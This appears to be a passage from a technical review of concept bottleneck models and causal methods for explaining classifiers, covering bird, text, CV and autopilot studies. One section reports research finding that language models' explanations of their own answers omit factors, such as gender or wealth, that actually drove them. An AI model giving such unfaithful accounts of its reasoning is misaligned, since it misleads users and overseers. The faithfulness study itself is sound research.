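The method can correct scores for parts of a bird that annotators couldn't see. In two pictures of ivory gulls, which are white, the annotators' score for a green back was 0.5, the value used when a part wasn't visible. The debiased model predicted 0.08, close to the species average of 0.06. A network trained on the original scores would have had to learn to predict 0.5 for these pictures. In seven of the twelve photographs that Bahadori and Heckerman present, all ten of the most suspect colour concepts had a score of 0.5.

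A picture of a pelagic cormorant, a mostly black seabird, is a less clear example. Its annotator scored both the back and the upper tail as definitely green, while the species averages were 0.12 and 0.07. The debiased model predicted 0.11 and 0.16. Bahadori and Heckerman blame the picture's colour and reflections for the green labels. But a pelagic cormorant's plumage has a greenish gloss in some lights, so the annotator may have described this bird correctly. Measuring success by agreement with the species average always counts an accurate label of an unusual bird as an error.

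Debiasing can change an explanation considerably. For one photograph, the ordinary model's leading concepts were grey, pink and purple underparts. The debiased model's were a duck-like shape and a spatulate (spoon-shaped) bill, which are more useful for identifying a bird. It is hard to tell whether the model found the bill in the picture or inferred it from other signs of the species.

### Species and habitat

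The derivation requires the context to be independent of the species, but a bird's surroundings depend partly on its species. Gulls appear against sea and sky more often than woodland birds do. In the Amazon Science article, Bahadori gives the example of birds with spatulate bills that are consistently photographed on water. The water is then a consequence of the species, a dependence the graph rules out.

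Suppose two species both have brown backs, and annotators give an average score of 0.5 for "green back" in leafy places and 0 elsewhere. If 80 per cent of the first species' photographs and 20 per cent of the second's come from leafy places, the species' average scores are 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting the overall average of 0.25 leaves +0.15 and −0.15. The debiased labels for "green back" are therefore still higher for the first species, and the error is now harder to notice because it is the same in every photograph of that species.

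Averaging can't stop the network from using the background either. After averaging, the target for "spatulate bill" depends only on the species, so any clue to the species, such as water, helps to predict it. A starling beside a lake could still get a high score for a spatulate bill.

In an experiment designed for another purpose, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared in its own kind of place, such as a forest path, and in testing the places were shuffled. The bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 per cent of the birds, compared with 63 per cent for the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues explain that birds with the same concept appeared in many places, which weakened the link between concept and background. But their labels depended only on the species, as Bahadori and Heckerman's do, and the bottleneck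 models' error was still at least twice as high as on the original photographs. Pasted birds may simply be harder to identify, but the result gives no reason to think that labels of this kind make a model ignore the background.

Averaging can also make it harder to separate concepts from each other. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (Heidemann, 2023) trains a separate model for each concept and gives more weight to photographs in which only one of two correlated concepts is present. If a species usually has both a yellow crown and a yellow breast, a photograph of one bird without the yellow crown helps separate the two concepts, but after averaging it has the same labels as the species' other photographs.

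### When the concepts determine the label

A bird's species plausibly causes its plumage, but in medicine the causal direction between label and concepts is often reversed. Koh and colleagues also built a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so the recorded concepts influence the label.

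Now suppose a poor exposure makes a radiologist see bone spurs that aren't there, which raises the patient's score for bone spurs and therefore the grade. Poor exposures are then more common among patients with high grades, and the average for each grade includes the radiologist's mistakes. The grade is not independent of the context, so it can't serve as the instrument.

The number of labels matters too. CUB has 200 species, which allows 200 different sets of averages. The arthritis data have only four grades, so every X-ray would get one of four sets, and patients with the same grade would get the same averages even if their findings differed. With only two labels, healthy and ill, each concept's target has just two values. If the network learns these targets perfectly, its prediction for every concept is a rescaled version of the probability of illness, so the explanation gives a doctor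 no information beyond the prediction itself.

This also undermines user corrections. Suppose half the birds of a species have red breasts, so the network has learned to associate the species with a value of 0.5 for that trait. A user who correctly changes the value to 0 for a brown female may move the prediction away from the right species. Koh and colleagues avoided this in their tests by using species-level labels as the corrections, but they call those results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species differ.

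### Random errors in concept labels

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Bahadori and Heckerman's experiments. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* examines a related method, which converts an existing network's internal representation into weights on concepts. It confirms most of that method's published results but does not fully reproduce others, including those on how well the converted model preserves performance.

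More recent work shows how much label errors can matter. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped a random share of the concept labels in CUB and then trained bottleneck models on them. Their results were:

| Labels flipped | Species accuracy | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

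Even perfect corrections could not fix the last model, because the part that turns concepts into species had also learned from bad labels. Average concept accuracy fell only from 96.5 to 85.4 per cent, but the loss was very uneven. About 23 per cent of the concepts lost more accuracy than the average, and for 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all in this group.

Park and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a training method that favours solutions whose error changes little when the network's weights change slightly. It raised accuracy by 3.9 points with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, but only by 1 point with 40 per cent. In the second, people correct the concepts with the most uncertain predictions. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) changes the training objective instead. With 40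 per cent of the labels flipped, simple bottleneck models trained this way could outperform more complex models trained with the usual objective.

Averaging by species would work well against random errors, provided they are independent across photographs. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so if a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, a majority vote is almost always right. Errors due to context are more harmful in one respect, because their cause is visible in the photograph. A network can't predict a random error in a new photograph, but it can learn to repeat a mistake that an annotator makes in green light.

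### Errors that follow the context

Newer bottleneck models often use labels from CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches a picture, because having people label every photograph is expensive. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that these labels may not reflect the concepts present in an image. If a program gives high scores for webbed feet to any bird near water, averaging the scores by species would correct the error for a songbird occasionally photographed by a pond, but not for waterbirds without webbed feet.

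Learning concepts without labels doesn't solve the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a system trained on dash-camera footage in which background features dominated and more important concepts, such as red lights, played no part.

Several methods address the background directly. *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) matches each concept to specific image patches, so a concept about the bill should depend on the patches that show the bill. This targets the lake and starling problem, which averaging does not address.

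In another approach, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), users review the concepts a model has learned and flag any that seem misleading. One task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds, where the background is an obvious shortcut. An earlier version, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention*, explains that deleting the flagged concepts is not enough, because the model can still use the shortcut if the remaining concepts are entangled with the background. The method therefore retrains the model on data rebalanced using a causal graph.

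Rebalancing can correct for a habitat that is correlated with the species, but someone has to notice the shortcut first. Averaging doesn't require anyone to identify the distortions, but it can only remove those that are unrelated to the species.

A correct causal graph between the concepts doesn't correct errors in the part of the model that processes the image. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses coloured digits. In training, a digit's colour indicates whether it is odd or even, and in testing this relation is reversed. The method removed the false link between colour and parity from its graph, but the image network still learned the false correlation. Accuracy reached about 90 per cent only after the experimenters supplied the true digit.

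Most of these studies measure accuracy, but explanations are supposed to help people. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies in which 705 participants classified either emails or photographs of two sparrow species from CUB. The models helped participants more than a predicted label alone, but only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and the participants actively changed the concept values. Bogani and colleagues also suggest that wrong concepts may reduce trust in the model. This could be a problem for a model trained on species averages, which may predict a striped chest because the species usually has one, even when the sparrow in the photograph faces away from the camera.

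## Image and text classifiers: measuring the effect of a concept

Street scenes with bicycles often have cars in them too. If a classifier gives such pictures a high score for "bicycle", the cars may or may not have contributed to the score. The most direct way to find out is to remove the cars and run the classifier again. Cleaning up the concept labels, as with the bird photographs, would not answer the question.

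### Changing one concept in a picture

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this idea into a definition. Concepts such as objects, lighting and background cause the image, and the image is the only thing that determines the classifier's output. The concepts may also have causes in common, which is why cars and bicycles appear together. For a concept C, an image I and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is

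CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Comparing the classifier's average output on pictures with and without the concept gives E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0], which confounding can make different from the concept's causal effect.

Producing a picture of the same street without the car is the hard part. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to generate pictures from a class label, a concept label and random numbers that stand for everything else. Changing only the concept label produces a pair of pictures, and the difference between the classifier's scores for them estimates the concept's effect.

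One experiment used pictures of a single bar, which the classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green. Because the researchers had drawn the bars, they could change the colour and measure its true effect on the classifier.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Generated pairs | Real picture and generated twin | Plain comparison |
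|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the classifier did not use colour, but the plain comparison still shows an effect because red bars were more often horizontal. In the second, the classifier used colour, but the effect was much smaller than the plain comparison shows. The fourth column comes from a variant that starts from a real picture and generates only its counterpart. Its estimate was about half the true effect, so the result depends heavily on how the generator is used, even with pictures this simple.

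### From pictures to text

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, considered such pairs too hard to generate for most text. For example, if someone deletes a politician's name from a news article, the rest will probably still reveal who it is about. They therefore changed the classifier's internal representation of the text instead of the text itself.

Suppose we want to know how much the adjectives in political news affect a sentiment classifier. Writers choose their adjectives partly according to the politician they are writing about, so the two concepts are correlated. The method trains a second copy of the underlying language model with two additional tasks. One penalises the copy for keeping information about the adjectives, and the other rewards it for keeping information about the politician, the control concept. Without the second task, the copy would also forget much about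 the politician, and the adjectives would seem to matter more than they do. The estimated effect is

effect = Σ over classes | E[f(φ(X))] − E[f(φ′(X))] |

where φ is the original representation of the text X and φ′ is the one without the concept. If the average class probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The method needs no edited texts, but it can control only for concepts that the analyst thought to include.

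*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) describes CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews and edited versions written by people. Annotators started from 2,299 reviews and rewrote each one to change what it said about the food, service, noise or ambiance, and tried to keep everything else the same. Including the originals, the dataset has 15,089 texts. The effect of an edit on a classifier f is f(edited review) − f(original review), and an explanation method has to predict this difference from the original review alone.

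Wu and colleagues trained a causal proxy model to make this prediction. The proxy starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to reproduce its output on ordinary reviews. When a review comes with a marker that means "the food is now good", the proxy is trained to reproduce the classifier's output for the edited review. A second version replaces the marker with internal activations copied from another review with good food. For one classifier, both versions had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. The marker version still reached 0.63 when human edits were replaced with existing reviews that matched in the other three concepts, which are much cheaper to collect.

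The annotators held the other concepts fixed. This makes sense for restaurants, because better food doesn't make a dining room quieter, but in a job application one concept can affect many others.

### Texts written from a causal graph

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) starts with a causal model and generates texts from it. In its CV data, gender, race and age influence education. Education influences work experience, certificates and volunteering, and these all help determine whether an applicant deserves a recommendation. Each concept has an equation with a noise term. A program draws values for the concepts, and GPT-4o writes a personal statement that mentions them. To vary the texts, GPT-4o also receives a persona, with details such as a family anecdote, and an outline taken from a real statement. It runs without random sampling, so the same inputs should give the same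 text.

A counterfactual text then takes three steps:

1. Keep the original text's noise values, persona and outline.
2. Set one concept to a new value.
3. Recalculate every concept downstream of it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

In one example, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also changes the nurse's department from psychiatry to intensive care, because gender influences department in the example's causal graph.

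| Dataset | Text | Label to predict | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Forum post about symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 998 |

In the disease data, the label causes the symptoms. In the other two datasets, the concepts cause the label.

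### Total and direct effects of a concept

The equations for the CVs include

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise)

experience = round(0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise)

certificates = round(0.15 × (education + experience) + noise)

The model is stylised, with every value coded as a number. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and even race is a number from 0 to 3. Suppose a white woman (race 2) is aged between 33 and 44 (age 1), with noise terms of 0.2, 0.5 and 0. Her education is round(1.4) = 1, a bachelor's degree. Her experience is round(1.3) = 1, or 6 to 10 years, and her certificates value is round(0.3) = 0, meaning she has none.

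Now change her gender and keep the noise. Education becomes round(1.8) = 2, a master's degree. Experience becomes round(1.6) = 2, or at least 11 years, and certificates become round(0.6) = 1. Suppose the other concepts stay the same, and a screening model awards 10 points for each level of education, 5 for each level of experience, 5 for certificates and 3 for being a woman:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
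| Original | 10 + 5 + 0 + 3 = 18 |
| Gender changed, everything else held fixed | 10 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 15 |
| Gender changed, consequences follow | 20 + 10 + 5 + 0 = 35 |

The direct effect of being a man is −3 and the total effect is +17. An auditor checking whether the model treats otherwise identical CVs alike needs the direct effect, which shows a small preference for women. The total effect is for someone who wants to know how this applicant would have fared as a man in the simulated society. The two effects are equal when the changed concept influences nothing else in the text, as with certificates here.

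Researchers use the term "causal concept effect" for both direct and total effects. The definition of Goyal and colleagues assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, which makes it a direct effect. Toker and colleagues use the term for the total effect.

Bjøru and colleagues calculated the effect of changing a concept, with and without its consequences for other concepts, in a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as attractive or not. They measured the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that changing a concept would switch the label, among pictures that now receive a given label. In their causal graph, makeup also affects whether a nose looks pointy and eyebrows look arched. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, adding makeup changed the label with a probability of 41.0 per cent if these consequences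 followed, and 35.3 per cent if only the makeup changed. The first figure isn't exact, because different structural equations fit the graph and the data equally well, but all of them give between 40.1 and 44.2 per cent. Ignoring the consequences therefore understates the effect whichever of these equations is right. This result still depends on the graph, and a language model helped choose the directions of its arrows.

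In the same experiment, the estimated effect of a concept depended heavily on how it was measured. With the concept directions of Kim and colleagues, a small step towards "arched eyebrows" raised the attractiveness score for 99.5 per cent of the women labelled unattractive. Among the young women in that group, actually arching the eyebrows changed the label with a probability of only 3.4 per cent. A step can raise a score but leave it far below the threshold for changing the label. The direction may also reflect other features, as the one for "CEO" reflected pinstripes.

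### How well explanation methods recover the effects

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five classifiers. Three were small networks trained on the generated texts (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5), and two were general language models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, which received only instructions. The methods fall into four families:

- **Rewriting.** Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edits the text to change the concept, and the classifier scores the result.
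- **Matching.** A program looks through other texts for the three most similar ones that already have the desired value. Five methods of this kind differ in how they measure similarity.
- **Erasure.** A method called LEACE removes the concept from the classifier's activations.
- **Attribution.** ConceptShap calculates Shapley values for concept directions. It ranks concepts for a whole dataset and can't explain a single text.

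The error below averages three measures of the distance between the estimated and reference effects, so 0 is perfect. The order score is the proportion of comparisons in which the method's estimates correctly rank two concept changes by how much they raise a class's probability, so 1 is perfect.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
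| Matching by predicted concepts (the better of two) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method compares texts by the activations of a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label. It did especially well when the classifier was also a trained DeBERTa network, with an error of 0.16, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o, so part of its advantage may come from the similarity between the two networks. ConceptShap ordered fewer than half of the concept pairs correctly on each dataset.

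In earlier tests on CEBaB, rewriting did better than matching. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark obtained its reference texts. People edited CEBaB's restaurant reviews, and language models edit in much the same way, but such edits do not follow the causal model behind the new benchmark's texts. This explanation has some merit, because an edit that changes only gender measures a direct effect, and the new benchmark compares it with a total effect.

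But that can't be the main reason. In the disease data, five of the seven symptoms influence no other symptom, so direct and total effects mostly coincide. Rewriting should do best there, yet it did worst, with an order score of 0.36, compared with 0.58 for workplace violence and 0.52 for CVs. Matching by concepts is also meant to estimate a direct effect, since it searches for texts in which everything else is the same, yet it beat rewriting on all three datasets. Another possible reason is a difference in style, because GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts available for matching, while Gemini wrote the edits.

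The results also don't clearly support the choice of instructions for Gemini. Toker and colleagues told it which concepts were confounders, to be kept fixed, and which were mediators that might need to change. They call this the best of the four prompts they tried, but in their results a prompt labelled "Fix All" had a slightly lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a better order score (0.58 against 0.54). Despite its label, that prompt also allowed causally linked concepts to change. The prompt that asked for only the one change did worst, as expected when the reference is a total effect.

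### GPT-4o's weak response to gender

The benchmark also measures how strongly each classifier responds to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in its class probabilities. In the CV data, changing gender moved GPT-4o's output by 0.208 on average, while the effect on the true label was 0.369. Toker and colleagues found low scores for race and age too and suggest that developers reduced the model's sensitivity to demographic concepts after its initial training.

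Their figures also allow a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o may just give less weight to education. In this graph, gender affects the true label only through education, and GPT-4o responded to education about half as strongly as the true label did (0.679 against 1.357). The response to gender is roughly 0.3 times the response to education for both GPT-4o and the true label. GPT-4o also responded weakly to certificates (0.227 against 0.599), which no developer has an obvious reason to suppress. In the interviews with nurses, its response to race was 0.724, the highest of the five classifiers and well above the effect on the true label, 0.484. Testing whether GPT-4o ignores gender itself would require changing gender while holding education fixed.

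### Explanations that models give of their own answers

Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman in 74 per cent of trials. When they swapped only the applicants' genders, the model chose the other applicant, now the woman, in 70 per cent of trials. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

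To measure how faithful a model's explanations are, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write new versions, each with one concept removed or replaced. The model under test answered every version 50 times. A concept's causal effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers before and after the edit. The effect implied by the explanations is how often they present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answers. Since each question has only a few concepts, the team used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

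Their edits keep all other concepts fixed and so measure direct effects. This suits the purpose, because the explanation is about the answer to one particular text. (Whether reasoning written before the answer carries an influence to it is a separate question, about mediation.)

On 30 questions designed to provoke social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The ranking is uncertain because the 90 per cent intervals overlap widely (GPT-3.5's runs from 0.42 to 1.00). All three models are now old.

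Single questions are more revealing. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing and never their wealth, but the causal effect was 0.03 for what they were doing and 0.64 for their wealth. With the information about wealth removed, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth made it more cautious, probably because of safety training.

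Faithfulness was lower on 30 questions from medical licensing exams, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. One question described a young woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect.

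### Edits that change too much or too little

An edit may change more than the concept and its consequences. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator trained on street scenes may add cars when used to add bicycles. Bjøru and colleagues point out that a generator trained to make faces look older may also turn the hair grey. Adding grey hair to the list of concepts makes the generator more likely to keep age and grey hair separate, but this helps only with concepts on the list.

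Low-quality pictures can also distort the result. Turning the hair grey changed the label from young to old for 58.0 per cent of men and 18.1 per cent of women. The generated pictures with grey hair were lower in quality than the others, and Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the result.

The same happens with text, even when every other input stays fixed. In one CV from the benchmark of Toker and colleagues, the applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium. In the new version, she has also led teams and increased client engagement, which the original does not mention and no concept on the list covers. Formally, this is part of the effect of socioeconomic background, because nothing else in GPT-4o's instructions changed, but a recruiter would attribute any gain in the score to leadership. Human annotators rated how plausible the pairs were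 as versions of one person's text, and the CVs averaged 4.07 out of 5, the lowest of the three datasets.

An edit can also change too little. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. For instance, the collapsed patient refuses meals and insists that she is fat. If an edit removes only one of these facts, the other still suggests an eating disorder, so each may have a small effect even if the two together determine the answer. Removing both at once would reveal their combined effect, and they suggest such edits for future work.

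Generated texts may also differ from real ones in how they convey a concept. GPT-4o had to mention every concept explicitly, so an applicant introduces herself as a "41-year-old Black/African American woman" and describes her background as low in socioeconomic status. Real applicants seldom state these things, though their names, addresses and schools may suggest them. A classifier could respond differently to such hints than to explicit statements.

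Toker and colleagues reply that the texts don't need to reflect reality, because an explanation only has to match what the classifier does with the texts it receives. This is a reasonable defence of the benchmark as a test of explanation methods. But rewriting did better than matching on CEBaB and worse here, so the ranking of methods depends on who or what wrote the reference texts. Anyone choosing a method for real CVs would do well to test it first on careful edits of real CVs.

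## Aircraft, driving and bird models: training concepts to carry the decision

A bird classifier may display the concept "red plumage" for every cardinal but recognise cardinals only by their crests. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* to illustrate an explanation that looks right but plays no part in the decision. They train a model so that the concepts it displays determine its output, whereas the methods in the previous section measure a concept's influence in a model that is already trained.

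A concept bottleneck model can still have this problem, even though it predicts the label only from concept scores, because a score can carry information beyond the concept itself. Suppose a model sorts clothes using the single concept "top". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the concept can't separate them. But if the concept predictor and the label predictor are trained together, the first may learn to score T-shirts 0.90, pullovers 0.95 and shirts 1.00, and the second may learn to tell them apart by those scores.

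Researchers call this leakage. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as surplus accuracy:

leakage = max(accuracy with predicted concepts − best possible accuracy with true concepts, 0)

If the three garments are equally common, a model that uses only the true concept can be right at most a third of the time, so a model that is right 90 per cent of the time has a leakage of 57 percentage points. In a causal graph, all of the picture's influence on the prediction passes through "top", but most of that influence does not depend on what "top" means. If a user corrects a T-shirt's "top" score from 0.90 to 1.00, the prediction changes to a shirt.

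### A wrapper around a finished network

Rountree and colleagues' method, CCW-Net, starts with a trained network, such as an autopilot, and freezes it. It then computes one vector (a short list of numbers) for each concept from the activations in the network's last internal layer. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present. Its direction can describe how the concept appears, such as the sharpness of a left turn.

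A new output layer, the head, calculates the output as a weighted combination of these vectors alone. A concept with a zero vector adds nothing to the combination but still takes up some of the weight, so setting a vector to zero is not quite the same as deleting the concept.

### Dividing an effect among several mediators

The concept vectors are mediators between the input and the output. With several mediators, splitting the indirect effect is harder than with one, because they may affect one another. Interventional mediation analysis, which Rountree and colleagues take from epidemiology, changes one mediator at a time and collects whatever is left over in a remainder. When X changes from 0 to 1,

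TE = DE + IE₁ + IE₂ + … + remainder

IEⱼ = E[Y(1, Mⱼ(1), others(0))] − E[Y(1, Mⱼ(0), others(0))]

Here DE is Pearl's natural direct effect, and "others(0)" means that the other mediators keep their reference values. Suppose Y = M₁ × M₂ and both mediators go from 0 to 1. The direct effect and both indirect effects are zero, so the remainder equals the total effect, which is 1. The analyst doesn't need to know the causal order of the mediators, but can't learn it from the result.

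### Three training losses

CCW-Net turns this analysis into penalties during training. Write h(M) for the head's output with every vector in place and h(0) for its output with every vector at zero. Let Dⱼ be the change from h(0) when only concept j's vector is switched on, and let Y be the correct output. The penalties, averaged over the training data, are:

- **Sufficiency:** ‖h(0) + Σ Dⱼ − Y‖², summing over the concepts that are present. Their separate contributions should produce the correct output.
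- **Independence:** ‖h(M) − h(0) − Σ Dⱼ‖², summing over all concepts. The separate contributions should add up to the total.
- **Necessity:** Σ ‖h(M with M̃ⱼ in place of Mⱼ) − h(M)‖², summing over the concepts that are absent. Replacing an absent concept's vector with M̃ⱼ, a vector typical of the concept when present, should not change the output.

A second network learns the distribution of each concept's vectors and supplies M̃ⱼ. An optional fourth penalty requires each present concept to account for at least an equal share of the total, so that no single concept accounts for all of it.

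Suppose two concepts are present and each vector is a single number, with M₁ = M₂ = 1. For the additive head h = 5 + 2M₁ + 3M₂, switching on both concepts raises the output from 5 to 10. Their separate contributions are 2 and 3, so the independence loss is (5 − 2 − 3)² = 0. With an interaction term, h = 5 + 2M₁ + 3M₂ + 4M₁M₂, the output rises from 5 to 14 while the separate contributions stay the same, so the loss is (9 − 2 − 3)² = 16. Training therefore discourages interactions, which makes the explanation simpler but may reduce accuracy on a task that needs them.

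The necessity loss is harder to justify. A concept is usually called necessary if removing it would change the output, but this loss penalises any change in the output when the concept is added. If the second concept is absent in the additive head, switching it on raises the output by 3, which gives a loss of 9. The head could avoid this penalty only if its output did not depend on the concept, and then the concept would have no effect when it was present either.

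Longer vectors ease this conflict because their direction can vary with the situation and the head can learn to respond only where the concept belongs. This may be why the causal losses helped mainly with 16 numbers per concept. At that size, they raised the share of influence passing through present concepts by 8.1 points in the aircraft task and 11.8 in the driving task, compared with changes of −0.9 and +2.4 points with one number per concept.

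### Results on three tasks

In the aircraft task, a simulated chase plane follows a manoeuvring lead plane, and the model outputs pitch and roll commands. The four concepts form two pairs, and exactly one concept from each pair is present: lead or lag pursuit (the chase plane's nose points ahead of the other plane or behind it), and climb or dive. CarRacing is a driving game with the concepts straight, left and right. The third task is to name the species in CUB bird photographs, with 112 concepts.

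The main baseline for the first two tasks is CW-Net, an earlier wrapper with one number per concept and no causal losses. The main baseline for the bird task is the bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues. Task error is the mean squared error of the commands.

| Task | Model | Task error | Influence through present concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | CCW-Net | 0.125 | 94.5% |
| Aircraft | CCW-Net without causal losses | 0.124 | 88.1% |
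| Aircraft | CW-Net | 0.122 | 50.0% |
| CarRacing | CCW-Net | 0.0419 | 89.8% |
| CarRacing | CCW-Net without causal losses | 0.0419 | 87.5% |
| CarRacing | CW-Net | 0.0015 | 33.1% |
| Birds | CCW-Net without causal losses | not reported | 91.3% |
| Birds | Concept bottleneck | not reported | 41.6% |

CW-Net's shares are what an even spread of influence over all the concepts would give, since two of four concepts are present in the aircraft task and one of three in CarRacing. Yet CW-Net predicted the two aircraft pairs with 91 and 98 per cent accuracy, not far below CCW-Net's 96 and 99. A model can therefore predict concepts accurately even when they have little influence on its output.

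Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, not the causal losses. In CarRacing, the losses add only 2.3 points, well within the uncertainty. CCW-Net's error there is 28 times CW-Net's, although Rountree and colleagues judged by eye that both could complete the task. A version with 16 numbers per concept cut the error to 0.0025, but its share fell to 75.3 per cent.

The bird result is the weakest of the three. The researchers set each concept to absent in turn and measured how much the output changed. In CCW-Net, an absent concept's vector is already close to zero, so the architecture almost guarantees a good score. The frozen network had also seen about 80 per cent of the test photographs during its own training. It is also debatable whether influence from absent concepts is a fault, because the lack of a crest is a good reason to decide a bird isn't a cardinal.

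### What the vectors carry

In CCW-Net, the input has no direct effect on the output because the head receives only the concept vectors. This follows from the model's design and is not an experimental finding. The same is true of the clothing model, where "top" carried the difference between a T-shirt and a shirt. A concept vector can carry such extra information because training ties only its length to the concept's label, leaving its direction free.

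The aircraft measure can't rule out leakage between concepts. Rountree and colleagues match similar situations that differ in one concept, such as climbing and diving, and swap the vectors between them. For "lead pursuit", they record how far its vector moves the output when climb changes to dive. A vector that described only the pursuit should hardly change in that comparison. A high share therefore shows that influence passes through the vectors of concepts labelled as present, but some of that influence may come from information about the climb that has leaked into the pursuit vector.

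Two further tests support this concern. In the first, Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept, which should have had no influence, to the aircraft model. Its vector carried 98 per cent of the influence without the causal losses and still carried 28 per cent with them. In the second, they made 10 per cent of the concept labels wrong. The share of influence through present concepts fell from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent, while accuracy on the pursuit concepts fell only from 96.4 to 96.2 per cent.

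Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to the wrapper, CCW-Net, which replaces the original network's final step with a new head. Because the new head may produce a similar command for different reasons, the explanations apply if the wrapper flies the plane but don't establish why the original autopilot would have turned.

### Concepts that cause other concepts

In an ordinary bottleneck model, every concept acts directly on the label. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from smoking and coughing. A reader might conclude from it that suppressing the cough would lower the risk. Newer models arrange the concepts in a causal graph. One such model, introduced by Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, generalised as well as ordinary networks, and correcting a wrong intermediate concept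 improved the predictions that followed from it.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* calculates each concept from its parents in the graph:

Vᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ(x) × Vⱼ, over the parents j of concept i

A neural network chooses the weights w separately for each input x. Suppose smoking causes bronchitis, bronchitis causes breathlessness, and one patient's weights for these two links are 0.7 and 0.9. If the model scores smoking at 0.1, it scores bronchitis at 0.07 and breathlessness at 0.063. When a doctor corrects smoking to 1, the other two scores rise to 0.7 and 0.63. An ordinary bottleneck would leave the bronchitis score at 0.07.

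Fixing a concept also blocks the influence of concepts further up the graph. In one test on photographs of celebrities, attractiveness affected a hiring decision only through the concept "qualified". Before the intervention, attractiveness had a causal concept effect on hiring in every model. Fixing "qualified" reduced this effect to 0.0 per cent in the graph-based model but raised it from 12.3 to 21.9 per cent in an ordinary linear bottleneck.

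The zero again follows from the design, because the graph contains no other route. But the network that sets the weights still receives the photograph, so an attractive face could change the weight given to "qualified". When the researchers removed some concepts from a simulated medical dataset, the linear bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.2 to 56.0 per cent. The graph-based model's accuracy fell only from 71.4 to 70.8 per cent, so something other than the remaining concepts was supplying the missing information.

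Kalampalikis and colleagues note that neither graph-based design accounts for how much this side channel contributes to the prediction. Their own model lets users specify which concepts may influence one another and which may influence each label, and it penalises reliance on the side channel. This stops irrelevant concepts from contributing, but a permitted concept's score can still carry extra information in its decimals unless scores are restricted to 0 and 1.

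### Combining a correction with the picture

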